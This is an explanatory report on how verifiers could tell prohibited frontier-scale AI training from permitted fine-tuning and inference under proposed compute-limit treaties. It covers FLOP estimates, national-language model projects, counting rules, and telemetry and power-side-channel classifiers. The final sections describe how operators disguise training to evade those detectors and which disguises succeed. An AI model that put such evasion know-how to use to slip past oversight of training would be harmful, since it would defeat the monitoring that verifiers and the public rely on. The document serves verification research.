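# Detecting prohibited frontier-scale AI training among permitted fine-tuning and inference

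## The same chips for serving, fine-tuning and pretraining

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Developers of large models do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are processors, mostly GPUs, designed for the mathematics of neural networks. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would cap training compute, partly because the hardware is easy to monitor. Accelerators are expensive, few factories make them, and training a large model takes thousands of them for weeks or months.

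Finished models run on the same kinds of accelerators used to train them. Suppose a state joins an agreement that forbids very large training runs but allows the use of existing models. It downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, adapts it to its own languages and public services, and offers it to the whole population. The state would be entitled to own the many accelerators this requires, but they would also be enough for a prohibited training run. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, has to work out what the operator is using the chips for.

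### What a chip does in each kind of work

A language model consists of parameters, billions of numbers used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could check on behalf of regulators, divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Training here means pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, nowadays trillions of tokens. Enhancement is smaller training afterwards, chiefly fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or behaviour. Deployment is inference, also called serving, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Continued pretraining falls somewhere between pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer takes an existing model and trains it further with the pretraining objective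 on new text, for instance in a national language.

Serving needs only a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by the parameters, layer after layer, to produce a prediction. Serving has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together in large matrix multiplications that keep its arithmetic units busy. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each decode step fetches the parameters from memory and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed usually limits how fast the chip can generate tokens. Operators partly offset this by decoding for many users at once.

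Training begins with the same forward pass, run on existing text so that the software can compare the model's predictions with what actually comes next. A backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The optimizer update uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times with new text. A large run spreads the text across many copies of the model, which have to exchange and average their gradients before each update or they would become different models. This exchange gives a training cluster a regular pattern of arithmetic and network traffic that serving lacks.

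Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of accelerators in fairly constant use, with regular patterns of communication and little internet traffic, whereas inference typically varies. This describes the largest runs reasonably well for developers who aren't hiding anything, but it fits smaller training less well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, so copies of the model training in parallel exchange far less data. Fine-tuning all the parameters and continued pretraining both involve the same operations as pretraining from scratch, so an inspector can't tell from the arithmetic whether the model is new or already trained.

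In a forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. (Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in some models is only part of the total.) The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. As a rule of thumb, processing D tokens with N active parameters therefore takes about 2ND FLOP for inference and 6ND for training.

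Take a model with 10 billion active parameters:

- Training it on 1 trillion tokens costs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.
- Answering one request, with 2,000 tokens of prompt and answer together, costs 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP.

The training run takes as much computation as serving 1.5 billion requests. Fifty million people who each send ten requests a day reach that total in three days. A large amount of computation is therefore not a sign of training.

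Both rules are approximate. They leave out the extra computation that very long texts require, and they count the operations the model needs, which can be fewer than the chips perform. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that training software often repeats calculations to save memory. This difference makes any account of where a chip's operations went somewhat imprecise.

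### The rule to verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, meaning training that comes after a model's pretraining, the ceiling would be 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but under these ceilings would need approval. The operator would have to report the code, data and expected compute beforehand, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to agree in writing. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without oversight, and running existing models would stay legal at any scale.

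The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which matters a great deal for a state that builds on open-weight models. Continued pretraining of these older models therefore falls under the 10²³ ceiling, however much it resembles pretraining. For a model with 70 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule means that a developer needs approval from about 24 billion tokens and reaches the ceiling at about 240 billion. With approval, a developer could train such a model on 200 billion tokens of national-language text and comply with the treaty, but training it on 300 billion would be a violation, even with the same code and chips.

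Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because, they argue, nobody can stop people from running models whose weights are already public, but large modifications could be prevented. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were already public. They call their numbers best guesses, open to revision. The draft also lets the treaty's technical body grant exceptions, for medical technology or self-driving vehicles for example, and these can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run above the ceiling may be lawful.

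*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover pretraining alone or also post-training and inference. A verifier needs this settled, because if only the original pretraining counted, a state could use enormous amounts of compute on an old model without breaking the rule, and there would be little for the verifier to detect.

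*Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated October 30 in the Federal Register, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, according to Heim and colleagues. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in the MIRI draft, which bans runs above its limit instead of requiring a report. They write that the order also required owners of very large clusters to report them, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second if the internal network was fast enough. Both requirements ended when a later order revoked 14110 on January 20, 2025, as the White House informed Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The 10²⁶ figure is still a useful marker for a frontier-scale run.

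### A fleet that could break the rule

A reference fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would have a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which equals the threshold for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110. Each accelerator's peak is close to that of Nvidia's H100, which Scher and colleagues rate at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

No fleet trains at its peak speed, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into useful work. Heim and colleagues assume 34 per cent in one example, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, the reference fleet delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

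| Threshold | FLOP | Time on the whole reference fleet |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval duty begins | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| MIRI draft: ceiling for post-training | 10²³ | 42 minutes |
| MIRI draft: ceiling for any training run | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| Executive Order 14110: reporting line (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 29 days |

The other two utilisation figures would change the last entry to 34 or 23 days, which is not an important difference. An operator would not need to put the whole fleet on one run, and doing so would interrupt the national service and immediately draw attention. The times in the table measure the fleet's capacity, which is ample under either set of thresholds. But a state that serves its whole population may need a fleet of this size anyway, so size alone is not proof of prohibited training.

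Scher and Thiergart say a data centre can be cleared of suspicion by showing either that it could not support a large training run or that it is not doing one. The reference fleet could support one. They suggest removing that ability by dividing chips into pods of, say, 128 and throttling the connections between pods, leaving enough bandwidth for text answers but not for gradients. This looks promising against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It is weaker for enforcing the MIRI draft's lower ceilings, because a single pod of 128 reference chips at 40 per cent utilisation reaches 10²³ FLOP on its own in about 23 days. For most of the fleet, then, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

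### Training or serving, permitted or forbidden

That evidence has to show whether the chips are training or serving and, if they are training, whether the training is permitted. It is easy to mistake progress on one question for progress on both.

In the MIRI draft, monitoring starts by distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. This would be enough if a state had promised to do no training at all, because any backward pass would then be a violation. But if the state is allowed to fine-tune, even a perfect training detector would raise an alarm every working day, nearly always over lawful work.

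To separate permitted from forbidden training, the verifier needs facts that can't be measured at a single moment: how much compute has gone into one model over the whole run, which model the run started from, and whether the run was approved. Heim and colleagues draw a related distinction between workload classification, which establishes what kind of work a cluster is doing, and compute accounting, which establishes how much. Even the two together can fall short, because the verifier also has to know which hours of chip time went into the same model. For example, ten thousand fine-tuning runs of 10²⁰ FLOP each add up to 10²⁴ FLOP without breaking any rule, while a single run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP on an old model violates the MIRI draft with a fifth of that compute.

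Reinforcement learning also complicates the first question. The MIRI draft counts it as training, but much of the work is generating answers, as in serving. The model then learns from the scored answers, and a single run can alternate between the two steps.

Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state that may try to conceal a violation, and they consider many methods based on power or bandwidth easy to fool. They give the hypothetical example of an operator who accepts training that runs 20 per cent slower to make it look like inference. A detection rate from a test with cooperative operators therefore cannot be applied to a state that is trying to conceal its training.

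### What a verifier can observe

The MIRI draft's article on chip use lists most of the available channels, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the human ones:

- Telemetry from the accelerator shows how busy its arithmetic units and its memory are.
- Power sensors record the electricity that a chip, a server or a whole building draws.
- Network taps capture the traffic between chips, including its volume and timing.
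- Chip accounts set the installed chip-hours (one chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour) against the operator's declaration of what the chips were doing.
- Re-execution repeats a sample of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results match.
- Inspectors and cameras establish which chips are in the building and whether anyone moves or rewires them.
- Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services may reveal the purpose of a run, which no sensor registers.

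Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build several largely independent layers of verification out of such channels. They say an operator could probably circumvent the technical channels until much more research is done. The human channels need less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

All the instruments on the list require the verifier to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat finding secret data centres as a separate problem, and expect it to become intractable first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The reference fleet is ten times that size, and a state that runs a public service on it has good reason to declare it. The problem here is to determine what the chips at a declared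 site are doing, when their location and number are already on record.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, largely because the operator can cut the power there as a last resort if monitoring leaves doubts. The MIRI draft requires chips to be turned off and kept off under observation where the verification methods cannot give sufficient assurance. A shutdown may be tolerable for a research cluster, but a state whose schools, clinics and offices depend on the service would lose the use that the agreement allows. Such a state therefore has its own reasons to want methods that can distinguish its lawful work from a violation.

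## Case reports: continued pretraining in national language-model projects

Several countries already do the kind of training that such an agreement would have to permit. Developers in Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia continue training foreign companies' open-weight models on text in their own languages. Teams in Switzerland and South Korea have trained models from scratch, starting with random weights. Reports from all these projects show how much compute a national project takes and how closely its training resembles a prohibited run. The developers reported the figures themselves, at a time when they had no treaty to evade.

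### Building on existing weights

The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national research institute, develop Japan's Swallow models. For *Llama 3.1 Swallow*, they took Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and continued pretraining on about 200 billion tokens of Japanese web text, Wikipedia articles, mathematics and code. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the larger model cost

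6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹¹) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The reference fleet could deliver that in 35 minutes. The next 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3 Swallow, came out in March 2025, according to the Swallow project's *Swallow LLM* page. According to ZenML's *Training a 70B Japanese Large Language Model with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), it was trained on 314 billion tokens in 16 days on 256 H100s. That comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP over about 98,000 chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at 38 per cent of their peak. This rate is ordinary for training, so the figures are consistent with each other, although ZenML is summarising someone else's report.

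The Swallow project's February 2026 releases start from newer models. *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes continued pretraining of OpenAI's two open-weight models on 400 billion tokens, and *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes continued pretraining of three of Alibaba's models on 200 billion. The smaller GPT-OSS Swallow has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, as *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) notes. Its continued pretraining therefore took about a tenth of the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Swallow, although it used twice as much text.

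Singapore's SEA-LION models cover the languages of Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION* (2025) reports continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Google Gemma model. For the fourth version, *OpenSeal* (2026) reports continued pretraining on about 500 billion tokens for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 100 billion for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but notes that the developers had published no technical report on it. AI Singapore did publish a report on the newest release, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), in September. That release starts from two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, and each training run used 32 H200 chips for less than eight days.

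*ALLaM* (2024) describes a Saudi family of language models that includes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, built by continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 2, and another with 7 billion, pretrained from random weights. The team experimented with continued pretraining first, because pretraining from scratch costs too much to repeat for every design decision. A lawful project can therefore give a team the code and experience for a larger run. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the family's Arabic and English dataset has over 3 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a tenth of that dataset would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training.

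### Training from scratch

The Swiss AI Initiative trained its Apertus models on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (2025) credits a grant from the centre under a numbered project. A public centre that allocates computing time this way has records that a verifier could request. The training recipes, including the software, are also public, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

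In South Korea's language-model competition, the government supplies chips to several teams and drops the weakest after each round. By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most information about hardware. The model has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and SK Telecom planned its pretraining around 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. It was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, roughly half of the 16.2 trillion collected, because the company lacked the chips and time to use the rest. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* reports that support will rise from 768 B200s to about 1,000 in the second half of the year, at about 40 billion won per team for six months.

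The table also includes the previous models of two Korean teams, from SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), and the newer model from Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). LLM-jp, which NVIDIA describes, is a Japanese project that trains from scratch and has 2.1 trillion tokens of training data. The compute column uses the 6ND rule throughout, and the last column assumes that the base models predate the agreement.

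| Model | Starting weights | Active parameters | Tokens | Chips and time | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 33.5 billion | 32 H200, 7.8 days | 2.4 × 10²¹ | free |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 150 billion | 32 H200, 4.8 days | 2.7 × 10²¹ | free |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 400 billion | – | 8.6 × 10²¹ | free |
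| SEA-LION v4, Qwen | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.9 × 10²² | needs approval |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 200 billion | – | 3.8 × 10²² | needs approval |
| SEA-LION v4, Gemma | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 500 billion | – | 8.1 × 10²² | needs approval |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 200 billion | – | 8.4 × 10²² | needs approval |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 314 billion | 256 H100, 16 days | 1.3 × 10²³ | over post-training ceiling |
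| Solar Open 2 | random, except 2.3% | 15 billion | 12 trillion | – | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | over general ceiling |
| Solar Open | random | 12 billion | 20 trillion | – | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | over general ceiling |
| A.X K2 | random | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 512 B200, 70 days | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | over general ceiling |
| A.X K1 | random | 33 billion | 10 trillion | – | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | over general ceiling |
| LLM-jp 172B | random | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | – | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | over general ceiling |

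If the agreement set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American executive order, every project described here would fall far below it, with the largest reaching about 2 per cent. At the pace of the A.X K2 training run, SK Telecom's 512 chips would need almost twelve years to reach the limit. A rough count of chip-hours would therefore be enough to distinguish a national project of this kind from a frontier run.

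The MIRI draft leaves no such gap. All five from-scratch models exceed its general ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a country could keep a programme like South Korea's only through an exception. Some continued-pretraining projects are above the lower thresholds and others are below, in some cases by small margins. Solar Open 2 exceeds the general ceiling by less than 10%, which is smaller than the likely error of the 6ND rule.

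The estimation method can also determine whether a run crosses a compute threshold. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) accept estimates based on either hardware or model architecture. For the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model, the two can differ widely. Training took about 6,000 chip-hours on 32 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation would amount to 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (an H200 has the same peak throughput as an H100), while the 6ND rule gives 2.4 × 10²¹. The chips evidently ran at about 11 per cent of their peak, so a verifier who assumed a normal 40 per cent would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 3.5. For Llama 3.3 Swallow, the same assumption gives an error of only about 6 per cent.

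Published models also account for only part of a project's training. The Swallow project completed an earlier version of Qwen3 Swallow but withheld it, partly because it failed to reason properly when prompted in Japanese. Discarded runs are normal in this work, and a declaration would have to include them.

### Why continued pretraining is the hardest permitted case

Fine-tuning with LoRA produces less traffic between chips than pretraining does, but continued pretraining has the same objective as pretraining, and developers deliberately keep much of the rest the same. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) reports that the first Swallow models kept the number of layers, internal dimensions and sequence length of their Llama 2 base. The team also trained on about 4 million tokens per update to match Meta's original training.

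AI Singapore also used a conventional recipe, with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that rose over the first 5 per cent of training and then stayed level. Each update covered 1,024 text sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. If the sequences were full, the smaller model went through about 18,000 updates, one every 23 seconds. An instrument outside the chips would register a long series of identical steps whether pretraining started from existing weights or from scratch. Both kinds of pretraining also use similar software, and ALLaM, LLM-jp, Apertus and the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model all relied on Nvidia's Megatron tools or a version of them.

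Unusually, AI Singapore's schedule omitted the final reduction of the learning rate, so that the model would remain adaptable in later fine-tuning. The learning rate is a software setting, and changing it does not change the amount of arithmetic per step.

What remains to tell the two apart is the starting weights, the data and the total compute.

The language of the training data and the order of training stages give a verifier limited help in telling continued pretraining from pretraining from scratch. Solar Open 2 belongs to a Korean national programme, but Upstage set the English share of its pretraining data above 80 per cent. Nearly half of the GPT-OSS Swallow corpus comes from the Japanese web, and the rest includes English, mathematics and code. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-OSS from before post-training, so the Swallow team applied continued pretraining to the post-trained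 model and mixed in instruction and reasoning examples. SK Telecom blended similar examples into the later stages of pretraining from scratch.

National-language projects can also improve a model's abilities outside the language. After continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS Swallow scored 23.3 points higher than its base model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The larger version gained 15 points on AIME but lost 8.6 on a set of difficult science questions in English. These scores reflect all three training stages, so the gains can't be attributed to continued pretraining alone.

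The start of a training log clearly shows whether a model began from random or already trained weights, but the difference soon fades. A model with random weights assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. For Solar Open 2, which has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, this gives an initial error (cross-entropy) of about ln 196,608 = 12.2. An already trained model starts much lower. When Upstage trained a smaller stand-in for Solar Open 2 from random weights, its error reached 1.8 after 21.5 billion tokens, under 0.2 per cent of the text in the full run. To use this difference, a verifier needs to see the start of the log and have a reason to trust it, such as the result of re-running a sample from the declared weights.

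Total compute separates the cases only if continued pretraining stays small, and nothing technical keeps it small. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters and train it on 5 trillion more tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is more than Upstage used for Solar Open 2. The reference fleet could do it in ten hours. A detector that recognises training would flag both this run and the Swallow runs. To tell them apart, the verifier would need a record of the compute and a rule for what to count.

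### The Korean dispute over "from scratch"

South Korea has already had to judge where a model's weights came from in a publicly funded project. Digital Today reports that the science ministry wanted domestic models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining, and that it excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could use open-source components if they could show that they had reinitialised the weights and retrained them on their own data, according to Asia Business Daily.

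Naver Cloud failed this test in January 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, Naver had used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. Encoders are separate networks that convert images or sound into a form the language model can process. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part played a minor role, but the ministry said the explanation came too late to count. Two other teams also faced accusations. Park (2026) reports that critics claimed Upstage's Solar Open had copied a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and that Upstage held a public session to rebut the claim. SK Telecom responded to claims that its A.X K1 resembled a DeepSeek model by saying that the similarity was in the code for running A.X K1, according to Digital Today.

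These complaints involve different kinds of borrowing, which matter differently for a compute limit. Copied code or architecture transfers none of the earlier training. LLM-jp follows the design of Llama 2, for example, but its developers still had to do all the training themselves. Copied weights do carry over earlier training, but the amount can be small. Korea's test was meant to determine whether a model was independent and did not try to measure that amount, which a treaty would need in FLOP.

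Solar Open 2 is hard to classify as either a new model or further training of an old one. Upstage copied 5.69 billion weights from its previous model, Solar Open, and set the rest randomly. The copied weights make up 2.3 per cent of the new model. In a test on a stand-in model, this method saved 41 per cent of the tokens needed to reach a loss of 1.8, but the test covered only the beginning of training, so the saving over 12 trillion tokens is unknown. If Solar Open had existed before the MIRI draft took effect, the ceiling for its successor would be 10²³ FLOP if it counted as further training and 10²⁴ if it counted as new. Solar Open 2 exceeds both ceilings, but a run using half as much compute would fall between them, and its legality would depend on whether reusing 2.3 per cent of the weights made it further training.

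### Three ways to count

The simplest rule counts only the compute an operator adds after the agreement begins, so the verifier doesn't need to know how someone else trained the base model. But an operator who starts from a strong model can reach a much higher total compute than one who starts from nothing, which is why the MIRI draft combines the rule with a lower ceiling for post-training. The rule also has to add up successive runs on the same model, or a developer could train in instalments that each stay under the limit.

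Cumulative counting adds the new compute to that of the base model. It tracks the finished model's capability more closely, which is presumably what the treaty is meant to limit, and it automatically includes training done in instalments. However, it can forbid almost all training by states that build on open weights. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters took 6.4 million H100-hours, according to Meta's documentation as cited in *Building Foundation Models on AWS* (Watanabe, 2025). At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the draft's general ceiling. Under a cumulative limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even an afternoon of fine-tuning such a model would be a violation, although anyone could still use the original.

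The third possibility is to limit new compute to a share of the base model's training compute. The European Union has a rule of this form, although it serves another purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with the legal duties that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects this to happen rarely. If the number of active parameters stays the same, 6N cancels out and the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The hypothetical run on 5 trillion tokens stays within the one-third limit if the base model was trained on at least 15 trillion.

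The result for Llama 3.3 Swallow depends on which rule is applied. The model is based on Llama 3.3, but the table uses the training of Llama 3, an earlier model of the same size, as a stand-in.

| Rule | What counts | Limit | Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute, ceiling for post-training | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ | fails |
| New compute, one ceiling for all training | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ | passes |
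| Cumulative compute | about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | fails |
| Cumulative compute, higher ceiling | about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ | passes |
| Share of the base model's compute | about 1.5% | one third | passes |

The share rule is generous to national projects, especially those with the strongest base models. A third of a 10²⁶ base is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times what SK Telecom used on A.X K2. The rule also depends on the base model's training compute, which its developer may never have published. Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't find or estimate that compute must use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk (the EU's category for the most capable ones), or a third of 10²³ (3.3 × 10²²) for others. Continued pretraining for Llama 3.3 Swallow used four times the lower figure, so if Meta's compute had been impossible to estimate, the same training could have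 made Swallow's Japanese developers providers of a new model.

The EU rule also depends on who does the training. The law firm Orrick notes in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. If the original provider continues pretraining its own model, the result counts as the same model, however much compute is used. This distinction makes sense for deciding who must keep documentation, since the original provider already has that duty. The same distinction in a training limit would exempt any state that had its own model.

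The rules also give a dishonest operator different reasons to lie about the starting weights. An operator could benefit by calling a continued run new under cumulative counting, or under the MIRI draft, which sets a higher ceiling for new models. Under a share rule, the operator would instead claim that the run started from the largest model available. The verifier therefore has to establish which weights a run started from, even when it has measured the new compute correctly.

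## Laboratory tests: recognising training from a chip's telemetry and power

A verifier has to detect that chips are training before it can ask which weights a run started from. One way is to use a classifier, which is software that learns from many recordings of chips at work, each labelled with what the chip was doing, how to label new recordings. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts, including classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in working data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

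In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 possible mechanisms, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Two experiments published later that year ran such tests.

### Nine counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from counters that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and its host computer. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, and it reveals nothing directly about the model's weights or training data.

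The experiment covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 were different kinds of work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each. Their classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 400 decision trees.

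On runs held back for testing, the classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

The held-back runs could still repeat workloads the classifier had learned from. In a stricter test on undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari withheld all runs of one workload at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. The small difference suggests the classifier had learned something general about training.

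A verifier would also want to build the classifier on its own chips and use it on someone else's. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn, each time training the classifier on data from the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out model was 100 per cent for eight of the nine and at least 99.4 per cent for the B200. These results slightly overstate how well the classifier would handle both new chips and new software, because many of the same workloads had also run on the chips used for training. Varied training data mattered a great deal, and a classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips.

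### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured current outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changing current without cutting into the wire, around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The models included Switzerland's Apertus 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the base of one of Japan's Swallow models, so they are close to what a national project would run.

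Their random forest sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that weren't in its training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second, so the equipment could be much simpler.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) repeated the design with 300 new recordings on the same type of chip. Its macro-F1 score was 0.933, compared with Gargiulo and Kulp's 0.955. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. The result is useful confirmation, but both studies used H200s hosted by the same company, so the method remains untested on other hardware.

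### Why training shows

Both experiments work because training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update. The backward pass triples the arithmetic per token. Rahman and Tajdari treat the extra energy this takes as a physical constraint on any attempt to disguise training. An operator can spread that energy over time or train less, but can't train the model without using it.

This is a good argument if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, but a power reading alone doesn't give that number. A chip that reads long prompts can work as hard as one that trains. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35 per cent, the ratio fell within the range for training, and prefill, the reading of prompts, came very close to training. A simple rule based on how hard the chip is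 working would therefore flag a lot of lawful serving.

The timing of a chip's work is more informative than the absolute levels of its power, memory and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari's deployable classifier leaves out those levels in the step that separates training from inference, and relies on how the readings vary over time.

Gargiulo and Kulp's faster recordings show the current dropping briefly during the optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip has to fetch and rewrite every parameter being trained, with little arithmetic for each one, so memory speed probably limits this step and leaves the arithmetic units partly idle. LoRA changes only a small set of parameters, so its update is shorter and harder to spot. The differences between the phases are clearest below 200 Hz, which explains why the slower recordings worked nearly as well.

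Large training runs may update the model less often than the laboratory runs did. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. AI Singapore's smaller SEA-LION v4.8 run, also on H200s, made an update about every 23 seconds if its text sequences were full. A five-second recording at a random moment would include an update less than a quarter of the time. The forward and backward passes might still reveal the training, but a verifier should record for longer than five seconds.

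### When the operator disguises the work

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested four on all 17 of their models, which added 680 recordings. The results depend heavily on whether the classifier had examples of the disguise.

| Disguised training | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Detection when the disguise was among the examples | 100% | 86–100%, on new models |
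| Detection of the hardest disguise when it was new | 42.6% | 48–88% |
| The same, with a second test | – | at least 98% |
| Loss of training throughput | – | 28.1–69.3% |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected new disguises 95.2 per cent of the time on average. This excludes two families of disguises whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and including them lowers the average to 92.2 per cent. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy on the whole set of workloads.) The average offers limited reassurance because an operator would choose the disguise that works best, and detection fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families.

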